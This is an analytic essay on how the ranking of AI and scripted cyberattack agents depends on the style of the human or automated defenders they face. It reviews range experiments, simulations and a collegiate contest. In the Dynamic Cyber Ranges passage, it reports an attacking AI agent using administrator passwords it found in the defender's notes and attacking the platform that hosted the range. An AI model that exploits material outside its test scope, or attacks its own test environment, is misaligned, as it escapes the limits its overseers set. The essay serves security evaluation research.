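The wandering agent looks stealthier against a defender who guards the shortest route and more conspicuous against one who spreads out. Whether real agents behave this way depends on how fixed their habits are. The models in Erdem's study tended to attack certain targets first, which a defender could learn and exploit, but an agent that noticed the guard and changed route would undo that advantage. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) analyses networks where an attacker can switch between alternative paths and concludes that assuming the attacker follows a fixed rule of thumb can leave the defender much worse off.

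In the game by Kouam and Rass, sensors never miss and the defender learns nothing from one check before planning the next, which limits what the game can predict about people. Real responders and hunters use what they find to decide where to look next, so both would probably do better against a wandering agent than the game's fixed placements do.

### Correlated traces, shared tools and mixed teams

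The assumption of independent chances is the weakest part of the detection formula. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, analyse what happens when two intrusion detectors watch for the same attacks. Even if the detectors work separately, some attacks are harder for both, and the chance that both miss becomes:

chance that both miss = Q₁ × Q₂ + covariance

Q₁ and Q₂ are the detectors' average chances of missing an attack. The covariance is positive if they tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some experiments on software faults, the covariance was much larger than the product Q₁Q₂.

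The same equation applies to one defender who reads two kinds of record. Suppose agent C is loud in half its runs, when a reader of either kind of record misses it 10% of the time, and quiet in the other half, when a reader misses it 90% of the time. Agent D alternates between runs that are loud only in network records and runs that are loud only in host records, and a reader misses it 10% of the time in the loud records and 90% of the time in the quiet ones. A defender who reads only network records catches each agent 50% of the time. Independence predicts that a defender who reads both kinds would catch each agent 75% of the time, but this defender catches C 59% of the time and D 91%. The agents have identical average trace strengths, yet they rank equal against the defender who reads only network records, while C ranks far ahead against the one who reads both. A tester who estimates trace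 strengths from averages over many runs would not predict this difference.

Shared tools produce a positive covariance between defenders' detections. Two defenders with N's habits who worked independently would catch A through network records 92% of the time. If they instead share the company's only network sensor, and A's trace strength of 0.8 means that the sensor records its traffic in 80% of runs, neither defender can catch A this way in the other 20%, and together they catch it in 79% of all runs. Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, found this kind of overlap in commercial security products, where significantly more exploits got past several layers of protection than a calculation that ignored correlation would predict.

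An agent may also leave stronger or weaker traces depending on the defender. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a study of automated defence, describes a decoy login service that would catch an attacker who is drawn to decoys but make a cautious attacker withdraw. A tester who scores detections would therefore count only the first attacker as caught, while one who scores successful attacks would record a failure for both, because the cautious attacker left without reaching its goal.

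Most SOCs work in teams, and a mixed team can cancel the effect of style. If N and H work independently and share what they find, they catch A and B 81% of the time each. Two defenders like N would catch A 93% of the time and B 53%, an average of 73%. The mixed team does better overall because its members have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about detection software. The two tools with the best individual scores may not make the best pair, so they recommend measuring each tool separately for each type of attack. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, also shows that the joint effect depends on how the methods' failures are related as well as on how good each method is.

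The mixed team's strength is a drawback for a tester, because in a trial that used only teams like N and H together, A and B would appear equally stealthy, and the tester would not learn that either agent could evade a team with a single style.

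## Experiments that varied both the attacker and the defender

A test of whether crossovers occur in practice needs at least two attackers and two defenders, with every attacker facing every defender enough times to rule out chance. To test this for AI attack agents, the attackers must be AI agents and the defenders must be people. None of the four experiments that come closest meets all of these requirements.

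| Experiment | Attackers | Defenders | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish range | Two settings of one automated tool | Four automated policies and five people | The attacker is not an AI agent, and there are too few people |
| CAGE-2 simulation | Two scripted attackers | Three defending programs | No people and no AI agents |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | One AI agent | Two AI models in several positions | No people and no second attacker |
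| 2026 collegiate contest | About 30 people, some directing AI agents | Ten student teams and one AI team | Each team faced its own attackers |

### Two attackers and five people on a Swedish range

Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 engagements on a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. The network had 37 virtual machines and belonged to an invented organisation that tracked maintenance, bought spare parts and stored salary data. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines to run commands. Each engagement lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals on an undefended network.

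The attacker was Lore, a tool that chooses its actions using machine-learning models and fixed rules. It is not a language model. Its Guided and Exploratory settings differed mainly in how directly it moved toward the payroll server. In the Guided setting, it ignored every machine that was not on the fastest route there from its foothold. In the Exploratory setting, it chose machines more randomly and also had more types of action available.

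Four automated policies defended the network. Every 30 seconds, a policy could respond to new alerts by switching off one machine or cutting it off from the other parts of the network.

- One policy did nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline.
- The heuristic acted against a machine whenever an alert there matched a known attack step.
- Vejde learned when to act by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, over two million simulated moves.
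- Vejde with noise learned the same way, but its simulator produced 1% false alarms and hid 1% of the real attack steps.

Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job, using a dashboard of logged events and a web form that triggered the same two actions. Three faced Guided and two faced Exploratory.

Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for how much its confidentiality, integrity and availability mattered. In every 30-second step, the attack cost rose by the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine Lore controlled. The defence cost rose by the availability rating of each machine the defender had switched off, and by half that rating for each machine it had isolated. The payroll server was rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. If Lore controlled it for an hour, or 120 steps, the attack cost rose by 840. Switching it off for that hour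 added 600 to the defence cost, and isolating it added 300.

The table gives the average attack cost with simulated employees present, followed by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the engagements varied.

| Defender | Exploratory | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 ± 546 | 2,883 ± 117 |
| Heuristic | 2,050 ± 662 | 1,479 ± 477 |
| Vejde | 1,815 ± 454 | 1,435 ± 590 |
| Vejde with noise | 3,032 ± 2,150 | 1,655 ± 122 |
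| People | 1,806 ± 356 | 2,141 ± 497 |

Exploratory did more damage than Guided against every automated defender but less against the human defenders. The attacker that a tester ranked as more dangerous would therefore depend on whether the tester used only automated defenders or only human ones.

The reversal is very weak evidence of a crossover. Against people, the two settings' mean attack costs differ by 335 points, which is less than either standard deviation. The two people who faced Exploratory had attack costs of 1,554 and 2,058, and the three who faced Guided had 1,568, 2,393 and 2,462. Of the ten ways to divide these five scores into a pair and a trio, five give a gap of at least 335 in either direction. Each person also faced only one setting, so the gap could reflect differences between the people rather than between the attackers.

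Some of the gaps against the automated defenders are also uncertain. Each policy played about 30 engagements, so if these were spread evenly, each of its figures in the table is based on seven or eight. That is too few to be sure that Vejde's 380-point gap is real. The large gap for doing nothing is certainly real, because Exploratory reaches many more machines when nobody stops it.

The reversal also disappears on another reasonable measure, the share of damage that a defender prevented compared with doing nothing. People prevented 83% of the damage from Exploratory but only 26% of the damage from Guided. Vejde prevented 83% and 50%, the heuristic 81% and 49%, and Vejde with noise 72% and 43%. By this measure, Guided was harder for every defender to stop, including the people. Changing the scale normally preserves a crossover, but this measure divides each attacker's cost by the cost of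 doing nothing against that attacker, so it can change their order.

If the reversal were real, it might be because a direct attacker gives people less time to decide. The paper does not report how quickly the five people acted, so this is a guess.

### The cost of shutting machines down

When the defence cost is added to the attack cost, the best automated defender depends on the attacker.

| Defender | Total cost, Exploratory | Total cost, Guided |
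|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Heuristic | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Vejde | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Vejde with noise | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Vejde with noise was the best automated defender against Exploratory, and doing nothing was the best against Guided. This is a change in the ranking of defenders depending on the attacker, rather than a change in the ranking of attackers depending on the defender. The same two defenders won in the engagements without simulated employees. Doing nothing had a large lead against Guided compared with the variation, but the lead of Vejde with noise against Exploratory is less certain because its total cost there had a standard deviation of 4,745.

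Guided captured few valuable machines, so a defender had little damage to prevent. With employees present, Vejde with noise prevented 1,228 points of damage by Guided but lost 4,157 points for its own defensive actions. An organisation would have to give damage about 3.4 times as much weight before this policy became better than doing nothing. Against Exploratory, it prevented 7,843 points of damage and lost 5,565 for its actions. Judged on damage alone, plain Vejde was the best automated policy against both settings, because it shut machines down most readily.

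Adding simulated employees also raised the total cost much more against Guided than against Exploratory. Against Guided, the increase was 80% for Vejde with noise, 101% for the heuristic and 109% for Vejde, mainly because the policies reacted to false alarms. Against Exploratory, it was between 5% and 14%. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Exploratory's scans of office computers already produced alerts like those the employees caused. A range without realistic background traffic would therefore have understated these defenders' total cost much more against Guided than against Exploratory.

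Human defenders had by far the lowest total cost against Exploratory because they shut down so little. Their defence cost was 1,069 against Exploratory and 815 against Guided, compared with at least 4,157 for any automated policy that acted. But against Guided, they did no better overall than a defender who did nothing.

Comparing the defenders with the do-nothing policy also revealed a problem that had left Lore largely harmless for several rounds. The researchers had at first attributed its poor results to good defending. After finding the problem, they began each day with a run of Lore alone. They did not notice during the evaluation that the machine where Lore started had no monitoring software, which meant no defender could see what happened there or remove Lore from it.

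The experiment is good evidence that a few people with a dashboard and two blunt tools can defend a network at much lower cost than these automated policies. It is weaker evidence about people facing AI attack agents, because Lore selects from a fixed pool of actions. It provides no evidence about defender style, because the researchers did not record how the five people worked. The shared dashboard also probably made them work more alike than they would have in their own jobs.

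### A direct and a wandering attacker in simulation

CAGE-2 is a simulated network that researchers use to compare automated defenders. Its two standard attackers resemble Lore's two settings. B-line tries to move straight to the operational zone, which holds the most important machines. Meander explores one zone at a time and tries to take over every machine there before moving on.

In each step, the defender can examine a machine, start a decoy service on it, remove malware or restore the machine to a safe state, which interrupts its service. The defender loses points for compromised machines, interrupted services and some of its actions.

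Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, tested three defending programs against both attackers:

- CARDIFF-PPO trained for 2,000 minutes beforehand and then chose each action almost instantly.
- POMCP had no training. Before each action, it simulated possible futures for a fixed time and chose the action that worked out best.
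- C-POMCP did the same but skipped actions that could not help, such as starting a decoy that was already running. This cut the number of possibilities it had to search by 90% to 95%.

The table gives the points each program lost over 100 steps, so a higher number means a more successful attacker.

| Defender | Search time per action | Lost to B-line | Lost to Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF-PPO | Almost none | 13.7 | 17.2 |
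| C-POMCP | 0.05 seconds | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| C-POMCP | 1 second | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| C-POMCP | 5 seconds | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| C-POMCP | 15 seconds | 13.0 | 15.9 |
| POMCP | 0.05 seconds | 38.7 | 50.2 |
| POMCP | 30 seconds | 29.5 | 44.3 |

The clearest crossover in the four experiments is against C-POMCP, where the ranking of the attackers reverses as the defender's search time grows. With 0.05 seconds per action, the defender loses about 7 points more to B-line than to Meander. With five seconds, it loses about 3 points more to Meander. Both gaps are more than twice the standard deviations of the scores involved, although each score comes from only three random seeds.

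The simulation proceeds in turns, and the attacker waits while the defender thinks, so a longer search time improves the defender's planning without slowing its reaction. On a real network, a person who responds quickly also leaves the attacker less time, so the simulation isn't evidence that quick defenders are weak against direct attackers.

The reversal in ranking between B-line and Meander must depend on the defender's method as well as its strength. POMCP with 30 seconds of search is a weaker defender than C-POMCP with 0.05 seconds, since it loses more points to both attackers. But it loses much more to Meander than to B-line, which would not happen if weak defenders were simply more vulnerable to B-line. From the weakest of these defenders to the strongest, the more damaging attacker is Meander, then B-line, then Meander again.

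The attackers' ranking also depends on the length of the game. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler ran games of 30 and 50 steps as well, and in these C-POMCP did worse against Meander than against B-line at every search time, so a test that stopped after 50 steps would have found no crossover. A likely reason is that an attacker that reaches the operational zone early can keep disrupting services there until the game ends, so mistakes by a defender with little search time do more damage in longer games.

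A defender's familiarity with the network can matter even more than its method. When Hammar and colleagues randomly rearranged the machines in two zones, CARDIFF-PPO lost an average of 429 points to B-line, compared with 13.7 on the network it had trained on and apparently memorized. C-POMCP, which plans afresh before each action, lost 13.3.

CAGE-2 shows that two defenders with the same records and tools can fare worse against different attackers purely because they choose their actions differently. The experiment has no live people or AI agents, and each of its two attackers follows a fixed plan whatever the defender does. It doesn't test whether people differ from one another as much as these programs do.

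### One AI attacker and three ways to place a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used a real AI attack agent, but tested defenders against only one. Most of its authors work for the security vendor Alias Robotics, which has an interest in showing that AI can defend networks. They first compared two models as attackers on eight undefended networks, with an hour per network. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, and the smaller alias2-mini captured none. The researchers therefore used Opus 4.6 as the attacker in every run with defenders, and both models as defenders.

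The researchers tried three ways of placing the defender. A chokepoint defender protected a single machine on a route they expected to be important. In the per-machine arrangement, each machine had its own defender. A central defender had administrator access to all machines.

| Defender's position | 6 machines, either defender | 30 machines, Opus 4.6 defending | 30 machines, alias2-mini defending |
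|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main web server | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Management database | Not tested | 20 | 20 |
| One employee's machine | Not tested | 21 | 20 |
| Every machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Central | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper also reports a defence success rate, the share of all flags that the attacker did not capture. On the large network, this rate overstates the defenders' effect because the attacker missed ten of the 30 flags even with no defender. A defender who achieved nothing would therefore score 33%. The defender on the management database scored 33%, although the attacker never reached that part of the network. The Opus 4.6 defender on an employee's machine scored 30%, although the attacker captured one more flag than with no defender. The best chokepoint defence reduced the number of captured flags from 20 to 18, a 10% reduction from the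 undefended run.

Even those two flags resulted from a defender's mistake. The Opus 4.6 defender told the web server to reject all connections before listing the exceptions, and locked itself out. Nobody could reach the server, so the attacker could no longer get to it or to an employee's machine connected to it.

The database defender never affected the attack, so its two runs can be treated as undefended. The attacker captured its first flag after 22 minutes in the run with no defender, and after 26 and 51 minutes in the two runs with a database defender. Chance alone can therefore change the time by almost half an hour. With a defender on the web server, the first flag came after 34 and 47 minutes. Both times fall within the range of the undefended runs, so they are not evidence that the defender slowed the attack.

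### Why a perfect defence cannot rank attackers

The per-machine and central defenders held the attacker to zero flags in every test, which is the least informative result for ranking agents. Suppose one agent captures 20 flags on an undefended network and another captures 10. If the defender blocks all access, both capture none, and the tester learns nothing about which is better at avoiding detection. The gap between them shrinks from 10 flags to zero, which technically counts as an interaction, but only because no score can go below zero.

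Zero scores also hide differences between defenders. On the large network, 30 separate Opus 4.6 defenders cost $63 to run and a single central one cost $1.31, yet both have the same score. The problem is clearer in a longer test in the same paper, which used a network of about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. The attacker compromised no machines against either defending model.

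The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack. It set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls, and looked for Windows attack techniques while the attacker was using Linux tools. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both in place before the test, kept the attacker out.

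The defended runs were also much shorter than the undefended attack. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over that network, and it gained only three machines in its first session of just over four hours. The researchers stopped the defended runs after less than seven and less than five hours because the attacker was making little progress. Holding the attacker to zero machines in five hours is therefore a smaller achievement than a comparison with the full 48 hours suggests.

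The per-machine and central defenders won by rejecting connections on every machine, which left every server unreachable. They weren't penalised for this because the test counted only flags. But a company whose customers and staff can't reach its servers has suffered much of the damage that a successful intruder might have caused. The Swedish range would have penalised the defenders at each step for blocking access.

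The size of this effect is known for another set of AI defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Each team defended one machine and attacked an identical one for 15 minutes, while the organisers' system checked whether the services on each machine kept running. This gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics.

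| What counts as success | Share of 46 results |
|---|---|
| Defender fixes at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defender fixes one and keeps all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 15.2% |
| Attacker gets in | 28.3% |

By the most lenient definition of a successful defense, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. By the strictest, they succeeded about half as often, though that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the apparent defensive successes disappeared when the services had to stay up. Balassone and colleagues did not test human defenders or compare several attacking models, but their result is a strong reason for a trial to score availability. Otherwise, a cautious team that keeps services running would look worse than one that shuts them down.

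*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* offers little evidence on how people's styles affect the ranking of agents, because its defended runs involved no people and only one attacker. Its most useful lesson may be about keeping the two sides apart. In one run, the attacking agent found the defender's instructions on a shared machine and used the administrator passwords in them to get past the defences. When the researchers blocked its intended targets, it sometimes attacked the platform that ran the range. In response, they put the two agents on separate machines and told the attacker what was out of bounds. A human blue team would need the same protection, since an agent that had read the team's notes would look stealthier than it is.

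### Ten student teams and one AI team

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is the only one of the four in which live people defended a network against attackers who used AI agents. Student teams run a simulated company's network while professionals try to break in. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report, describes the final in April 2026. Ten teams of eight students competed, each having won a regional contest. An eleventh team consisted of up to 32 AI agents from Anthropic, which worked with little human help. The agents finished seventh of the eleven teams.

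According to Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), the judges' final score covers how well a team detects and responds to threats, keeps services such as email running and completes business tasks. A team that catches every intruder can therefore still lose places because of a late report.

The attackers chose the targets and corrected their AI agents' errors, so the results reflect the combined performance of each person and their agents. One attacker used agents to try to plant malicious software on dozens of machines at once, and one of the agents installed it on the attacker's own computer to find out what it did. Another case shows how quickly an agent can exploit a defender's mistake. The agent noticed that a team had installed new software, looked up the default password and broke in while the attacker using it was out getting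 lunch.

The way attackers were assigned is a bigger obstacle. Qweary (2026), one of about 30 attackers, writes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that each defending team had its own two to four attackers, who rarely attacked other teams. The Star reports that two attackers, both relying heavily on Claude Code, attacked the AI team while the others attacked the students. The AI team's seventh place could reflect its own ability, that of its two attackers, or both.

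The contest tested 11 of the 121 possible pairings between its 11 groups of attackers and 11 defending teams, with each group facing a different team. Measuring an interaction between attackers and defenders requires at least two results from the same attackers and two from the same defenders. A contest with one result per group cannot provide that, even if it runs for longer.

The one common element was malicious software that the attackers planted on every team's network. One student team was the first to find it. When the attackers activated the software, Qweary recalls, the scoreboard turned almost entirely red for every team except that one. Yet the team finished only sixth among the students. Its performance, best against one attack and average against the whole set, is what one would expect if teams have different strengths or if this team was lucky once.

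The teams' own descriptions give some hints about style. A member of the winning team said that the contest rewarded watching for unfamiliar network traffic and hunting from there. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) reports that the university's team finished sixth and that its captain named network-level monitoring as an area to work on. The sixth place suggests that this is the team Qweary faced. Qweary describes it as fast and attentive to detail, but says that it logged every packet, which made it easy to fill up one of its disks. Both accounts can be true if the team recorded more traffic than it could watch. These remarks were made after the event, though, and nobody counted the teams' searches or the investigations they started without an alert.

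Qweary also reports that the attackers' AI tools often refused to touch the simulated industrial equipment, such as a water treatment plant. A defending team that happened to face a less willing agent would have had an easier time protecting that equipment, whatever the team's defensive style.

Earlier contests did not always treat AI and human defenders equally. Anthropic entered Claude as a defender in two regional events in 2025. Claude came tenth of 28 teams in a qualifying round, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than the human teams. It came sixth of nine in the regional final, where, unlike the students, it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

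*When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (Qweary, 2026) describes a two-day regional final in March 2026 that came closer to a proper comparison. It had nine blue teams and a blue team made up entirely of AI agents. Every attacker could attack every team, so the same person and the same AI tools met several defenders. Attackers still decided how much time to spend on each team, and they probably spent more on teams where they were already inside. To produce evidence about defender style, the organisers would have to record what each attacker did to each team and for how long, and publish the results for each pairing instead of one total per team.

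## Defenders who change their style during a trial

A defender's style may change in response to the attacking agent. An analyst who normally waits for alerts may start searching the logs after two hours without one, and a hunter may drop a search when the alert queue fills up. Part of what a tester records as the defender's style is then a response to the agent, even when that style seems to be what exposed the agent.

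### How a response can pass for a habit

Suppose the same defenders face a noisy agent in 100 engagements and a quiet agent in another 100. The noisy agent keeps the alert queue full, so the defenders hunt in only 20 of its engagements. The quiet agent leaves the queue almost empty, so they hunt in 80. They catch the noisy agent 60% of the time and the quiet agent 30% of the time, whether they hunt or not.

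| | Noisy agent caught | Quiet agent caught | Both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements with hunting | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 36% |
| Engagements without hunting | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54% |

A tester who pools the results for the two agents will conclude that hunting is the weaker style by 18 points, although it made no difference against either agent. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing styles separately for each agent, or by measuring each defender's style before the trial.

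Adaptation can also remove a real crossover. In the earlier invented example, responders catch 90% of noisy intrusions and 30% of quiet ones, while hunters catch 50% and 70%. Suppose each defender meets the same kind of intrusion six times and, from the third engagement on, uses whichever style catches more of them. Responders facing quiet intrusions catch 30% in the first two engagements and 70% in the other four, averaging 57%. Hunters facing noisy ones go from 50% to 90% and average 77%. Both groups then catch noisy intrusions more often than quiet ones, so the crossover disappears.

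| | Noisy intrusions caught | Quiet intrusions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited as responders | 90% | 57% |
| Recruited as hunters | 77% | 70% |

Both groups now catch noisy intrusions more often than quiet ones, and the interaction has fallen from 80 points to 27. With the same people and agents, a tester would report a crossover after two engagements per defender but not after six.

An indicator of a defender's style has to stay stable against different agents before a tester can call it a habit. A defender who starts 20% to 30% of investigations without an alert in each of four engagements against one agent may be responding to that agent the same way each time.

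### Two scripted attackers and 120 people

The best experiment on how human defenders adjust to an attacker is in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023). Participants play a browser game in which they defend a company network of seven machines in three zones. The attacker tries to reach the operational server in the innermost zone, and the player loses points for every machine on which the attacker has administrator rights.

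In each step, the player takes one of four actions. Monitor covers the whole network, while the other three apply to one machine. Analyze examines it, Remove deletes malicious software from it, and Restore resets it. The screen lists the latest activity on each machine and how far the attacker has compromised it, but some of the attacker's moves don't appear. The player then sees how many points they lost in the last step.

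The attackers are the two scripts from the CAGE-2 simulation, Beeline and Meander. Beeline has prior knowledge of the network and takes a direct route, while Meander lacks that knowledge and wanders.

The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only 12 had both more than five years of experience in network operations or security and a master's degree in a related field. After two short practice games, each participant played seven episodes of 25 steps against the same randomly chosen attacker. The network started in the same state every time, and players could think for as long as they liked.

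| Average per episode | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.12 | 34.76 |
| Points a player loses by doing nothing | 160 | 100 |
| Share of that maximum lost | 35% | 35% |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps needed to remove the attacker from that server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline was clearly the harder opponent by points, as the researchers had predicted. Players lost 61% more points against Beeline than against Meander, and Beeline disrupted the server almost twice as often and stayed on it about twice as long. All three differences are statistically significant, although players' results varied a great deal. The standard deviation of the loss was 50.73 points against Beeline and 30.40 against Meander, nearly as large as the average losses.

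Players prevented 65% of the damage a passive player would have taken, whichever attacker they faced, so the two attackers tie on this scale. A company that wants to know how much harm an attacker will do should count points, while a tester who wants to know how well people can counter an attacker should adjust for the greater damage Beeline does when nobody resists. A report that Beeline is "harder for people" is true only if difficulty is measured in points.

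### What practice did to the ranking

Over the seven episodes, both the loss and the number of disruptions fell significantly for players facing Beeline. Neither trend was significant for players facing Meander, though the fall in disruptions came close (p = 0.07). Recovery time did not improve reliably in either group. So players facing Beeline got better at keeping the attacker out of the operational server, but not reliably better at removing it afterwards.

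By the end, the Beeline group had only caught up with the Meander group in points, but it had overtaken that group when losses are measured as a share of the maximum. Both groups lost 35% of the maximum on average over the session, and only the losses to Beeline fell clearly, so the share lost to Beeline must have been higher than the share lost to Meander in the early episodes and lower in the late ones. If both groups ended on a loss of 35 points, for instance, that would be 22% of the maximum against Beeline and 35% against Meander.

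A tester who scored shares would thus rank Beeline as more dangerous after the first episode and Meander as more dangerous after the seventh. A tester who scored points would see a large gap between the two shrink to almost nothing. Either way, the ranking depended on how often the defenders had already met the attackers.

The experiment may have exaggerated the difference in learning, because Beeline did more damage at the start, which left players more room to improve, and because they could earn more by improving against it. Players received a bonus of half a cent for each point their total loss was below 1,120, the most anyone could lose to Beeline in seven episodes. A player who did nothing would have received $2.10 against Meander and nothing against Beeline.

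Prebot and colleagues attribute the result to Beeline's predictability. Beeline takes the same short route through few machines, so a player who has watched it a few times can work out where it will go next. A computer model of a learning defender supports this explanation. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared the same 120 players with a program that stores each situation it meets, the action it took and the result, then picks the action that worked best in similar situations. Forty copies of the program played 2,000 episodes against each attacker. Like the people, they lost more to Beeline at first, then improved more against it.

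The program has no temperament or training, so the difference in learning must come from the attackers and the game. It also improved against Meander, given enough episodes, and people might have too if they had played more than seven.

### Reactive, proactive and passive play

To see whether players changed their style as well as their scores, Prebot and colleagues sorted their moves into three groups, using rules that covered 91% of all moves:

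- Reactive moves repair damage, such as cleaning a machine that the attacker has already compromised.
- Proactive moves stop the attacker's next step, for instance by preventing it from compromising a machine. Repeating a successful action also counted.
- Passive moves are Monitor and Analyze, which don't slow the attacker down.

| Share of moves | Against Beeline | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
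| Reactive | 27% | 26% |
| Proactive | 19% | 15% |
| Passive | 48% | 45% |

Defenders played more proactively and less reactively over the seven episodes. The increase in proactive play was significant against Beeline but not against Meander (p = 0.068 after correction). A direct test of whether the two groups changed differently gave p = 0.045, which is modest evidence that Beeline in particular made people more proactive.

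Players were assigned to attackers at random, so any difference between the groups beyond chance is an effect of the attacker. The two attackers behave alike for about the first eight steps of an episode, and the two groups of players did too. From step 11 on, players used Monitor more against Beeline and Remove more against Meander. Meander spreads over more machines at that stage, which probably gave its opponents more to clean up. A tester who looked only at those steps might have mistaken this effect of the attackers for a difference in style, labelling the Beeline players watchers and the Meander players quick responders.

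But the overall mix of moves was almost the same against both attackers. The average share of proactive play differed by four percentage points between the groups, much less than the standard deviation of about 20 points within each group. On this evidence, players mostly brought their style with them or developed it themselves, and the opponent had a smaller effect.

Players with a larger share of proactive moves lost fewer points (a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those with more passive moves lost more. The first correlation results partly from how moves were coded. A Remove just before the attacker compromises a machine counts as proactive, while a Remove one step later counts as reactive. Better timing therefore raises both the proactive share and the score, even if the player's intention was the same. The growth in proactive play against Beeline may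 likewise mean that players had learned where to act, without any change in their general approach.

The game's labels also don't match the styles of real defenders. A threat hunter spends most of an engagement reading records, which the game would count as passive play. Protecting a machine because the attacker always goes there next counts as proactive, but it is closer to guarding a known route. The experiment shows people adjusting to a predictable attacker, but it doesn't show responders becoming hunters.

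### Attackers that learn from the defender

Beeline made the same moves however well the players defended, so a defender could memorise its route. That advantage disappears when the attacker learns, because its next route may be different. In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) had people play a simplified laboratory game against a simulated attacker and found that adaptive attackers were harder to defend against than random ones.

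In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) turned the learning program into an attacker and compared it with an efficient scripted attacker that was trying to reach the operational server of a simulated network. They concluded that the learning attacker can be more challenging. This suggests that testers who use only scripted attackers may underestimate how hard it would be to defend against an attacker with human-like learning. However, the study had no human players, and people might adapt to such an attacker better or worse than simulated defenders do.

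In the most recent game, people played directly against a learning attacker. For *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) recruited 83 Mechanical Turk workers who said they worked in software and IT services, and analysed the 80 who finished. Each played 40 rounds on a map of six points, which represented weaknesses in a cloud system and held different amounts of data. In every round, the player protected one point and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded only if the player had protected a different point. The score was the share of data that remained safe.

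The attacker learned by trial and error which points gave the highest payoffs. It made 66% of its choices at random in the first ten rounds, then 32%, 16% and finally 8% in the last ten. Half the players saw only the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of where the attack might go next. Two automated defenders also faced the same attacker, with and without the same kind of forecast.

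The order of the defenders changed as the attacker learned:

| Rounds | Random choices by the attacker | Higher average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | People |
| 11–20 | 32% | Automated defenders |
| 21–30 | 16% | People |
| 31–40 | 8% | People |

The gaps between people and programs were small compared with the variation at every stage, so the researchers rightly treat the comparison as descriptive. It still gives a reason to report results by stage, because a tester who looked only at rounds 11 to 20 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at the last 20 rounds.

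The forecasts made no reliable difference. Players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data, compared with 85.3% for players without them. The players had chosen between two job listings, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

The scoring left little room for any difference to show. The attacker can take at most one point of six in a round, so if both sides chose at random, the defender would still keep 86% of the data on average. The attacker made only about 30% of its choices at random and otherwise aimed where it expected the best return, but the players' scores are still weak evidence of skill.

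### A stable way of changing

The clearest result of the 40-round game was that people returned to the point they had just protected more often than chance after a successful defence and less often after a failed one. Choosing among the six points at random would mean returning 17% of the time. After a success, players returned 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they returned 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. The automated defenders showed no comparable pattern.

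Aref and colleagues link this pattern to prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They acknowledge that a simpler rule, to stay after a win and switch after a loss, predicts the same pattern, and that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The rule matters more to a tester than its cause, because a defender who follows it changes style in a regular way.

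A player who tends to defend the same point twice in a row can stop one attacker more often than another, even when the player's skill and the available records stay the same. After the player blocks an attack on one point, an attacker that tries that point again will find it defended 27% to 36% of the time. If the player spreads the remaining choices evenly, an attacker that switches to another point will find it defended only 13% to 15% of the time.

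AI attack agents may well differ in this respect, since some retry a failed step many times and others move on. It is less clear whether SOC analysts also stay after a win. An analyst who has just blocked an intruder on a file server has good reasons to keep watching it that did not exist in the game, such as the intruder's interest in the server's contents.

### Agents that change when they meet resistance

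The attacker may also adapt, and then the defender's style determines which of the agent's behaviors the tester sees. Suppose an agent controls five machines and goes quiet as soon as it loses one. A defender has an 80% chance of finding each remaining machine while the agent is noisy, and a 30% chance once it is quiet. A defender who finds the first machine and keeps watching will find 3.2 of the other four on average, while one who disconnects it at once will find 1.2. If the agent always stayed noisy, both would find 3.2.

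A tester who observed only the quick defender would call the adaptive agent stealthy. With the patient defender, the two agents would look identical. The patient defender gets a better view but leaves the agent in control of the first machine for longer.
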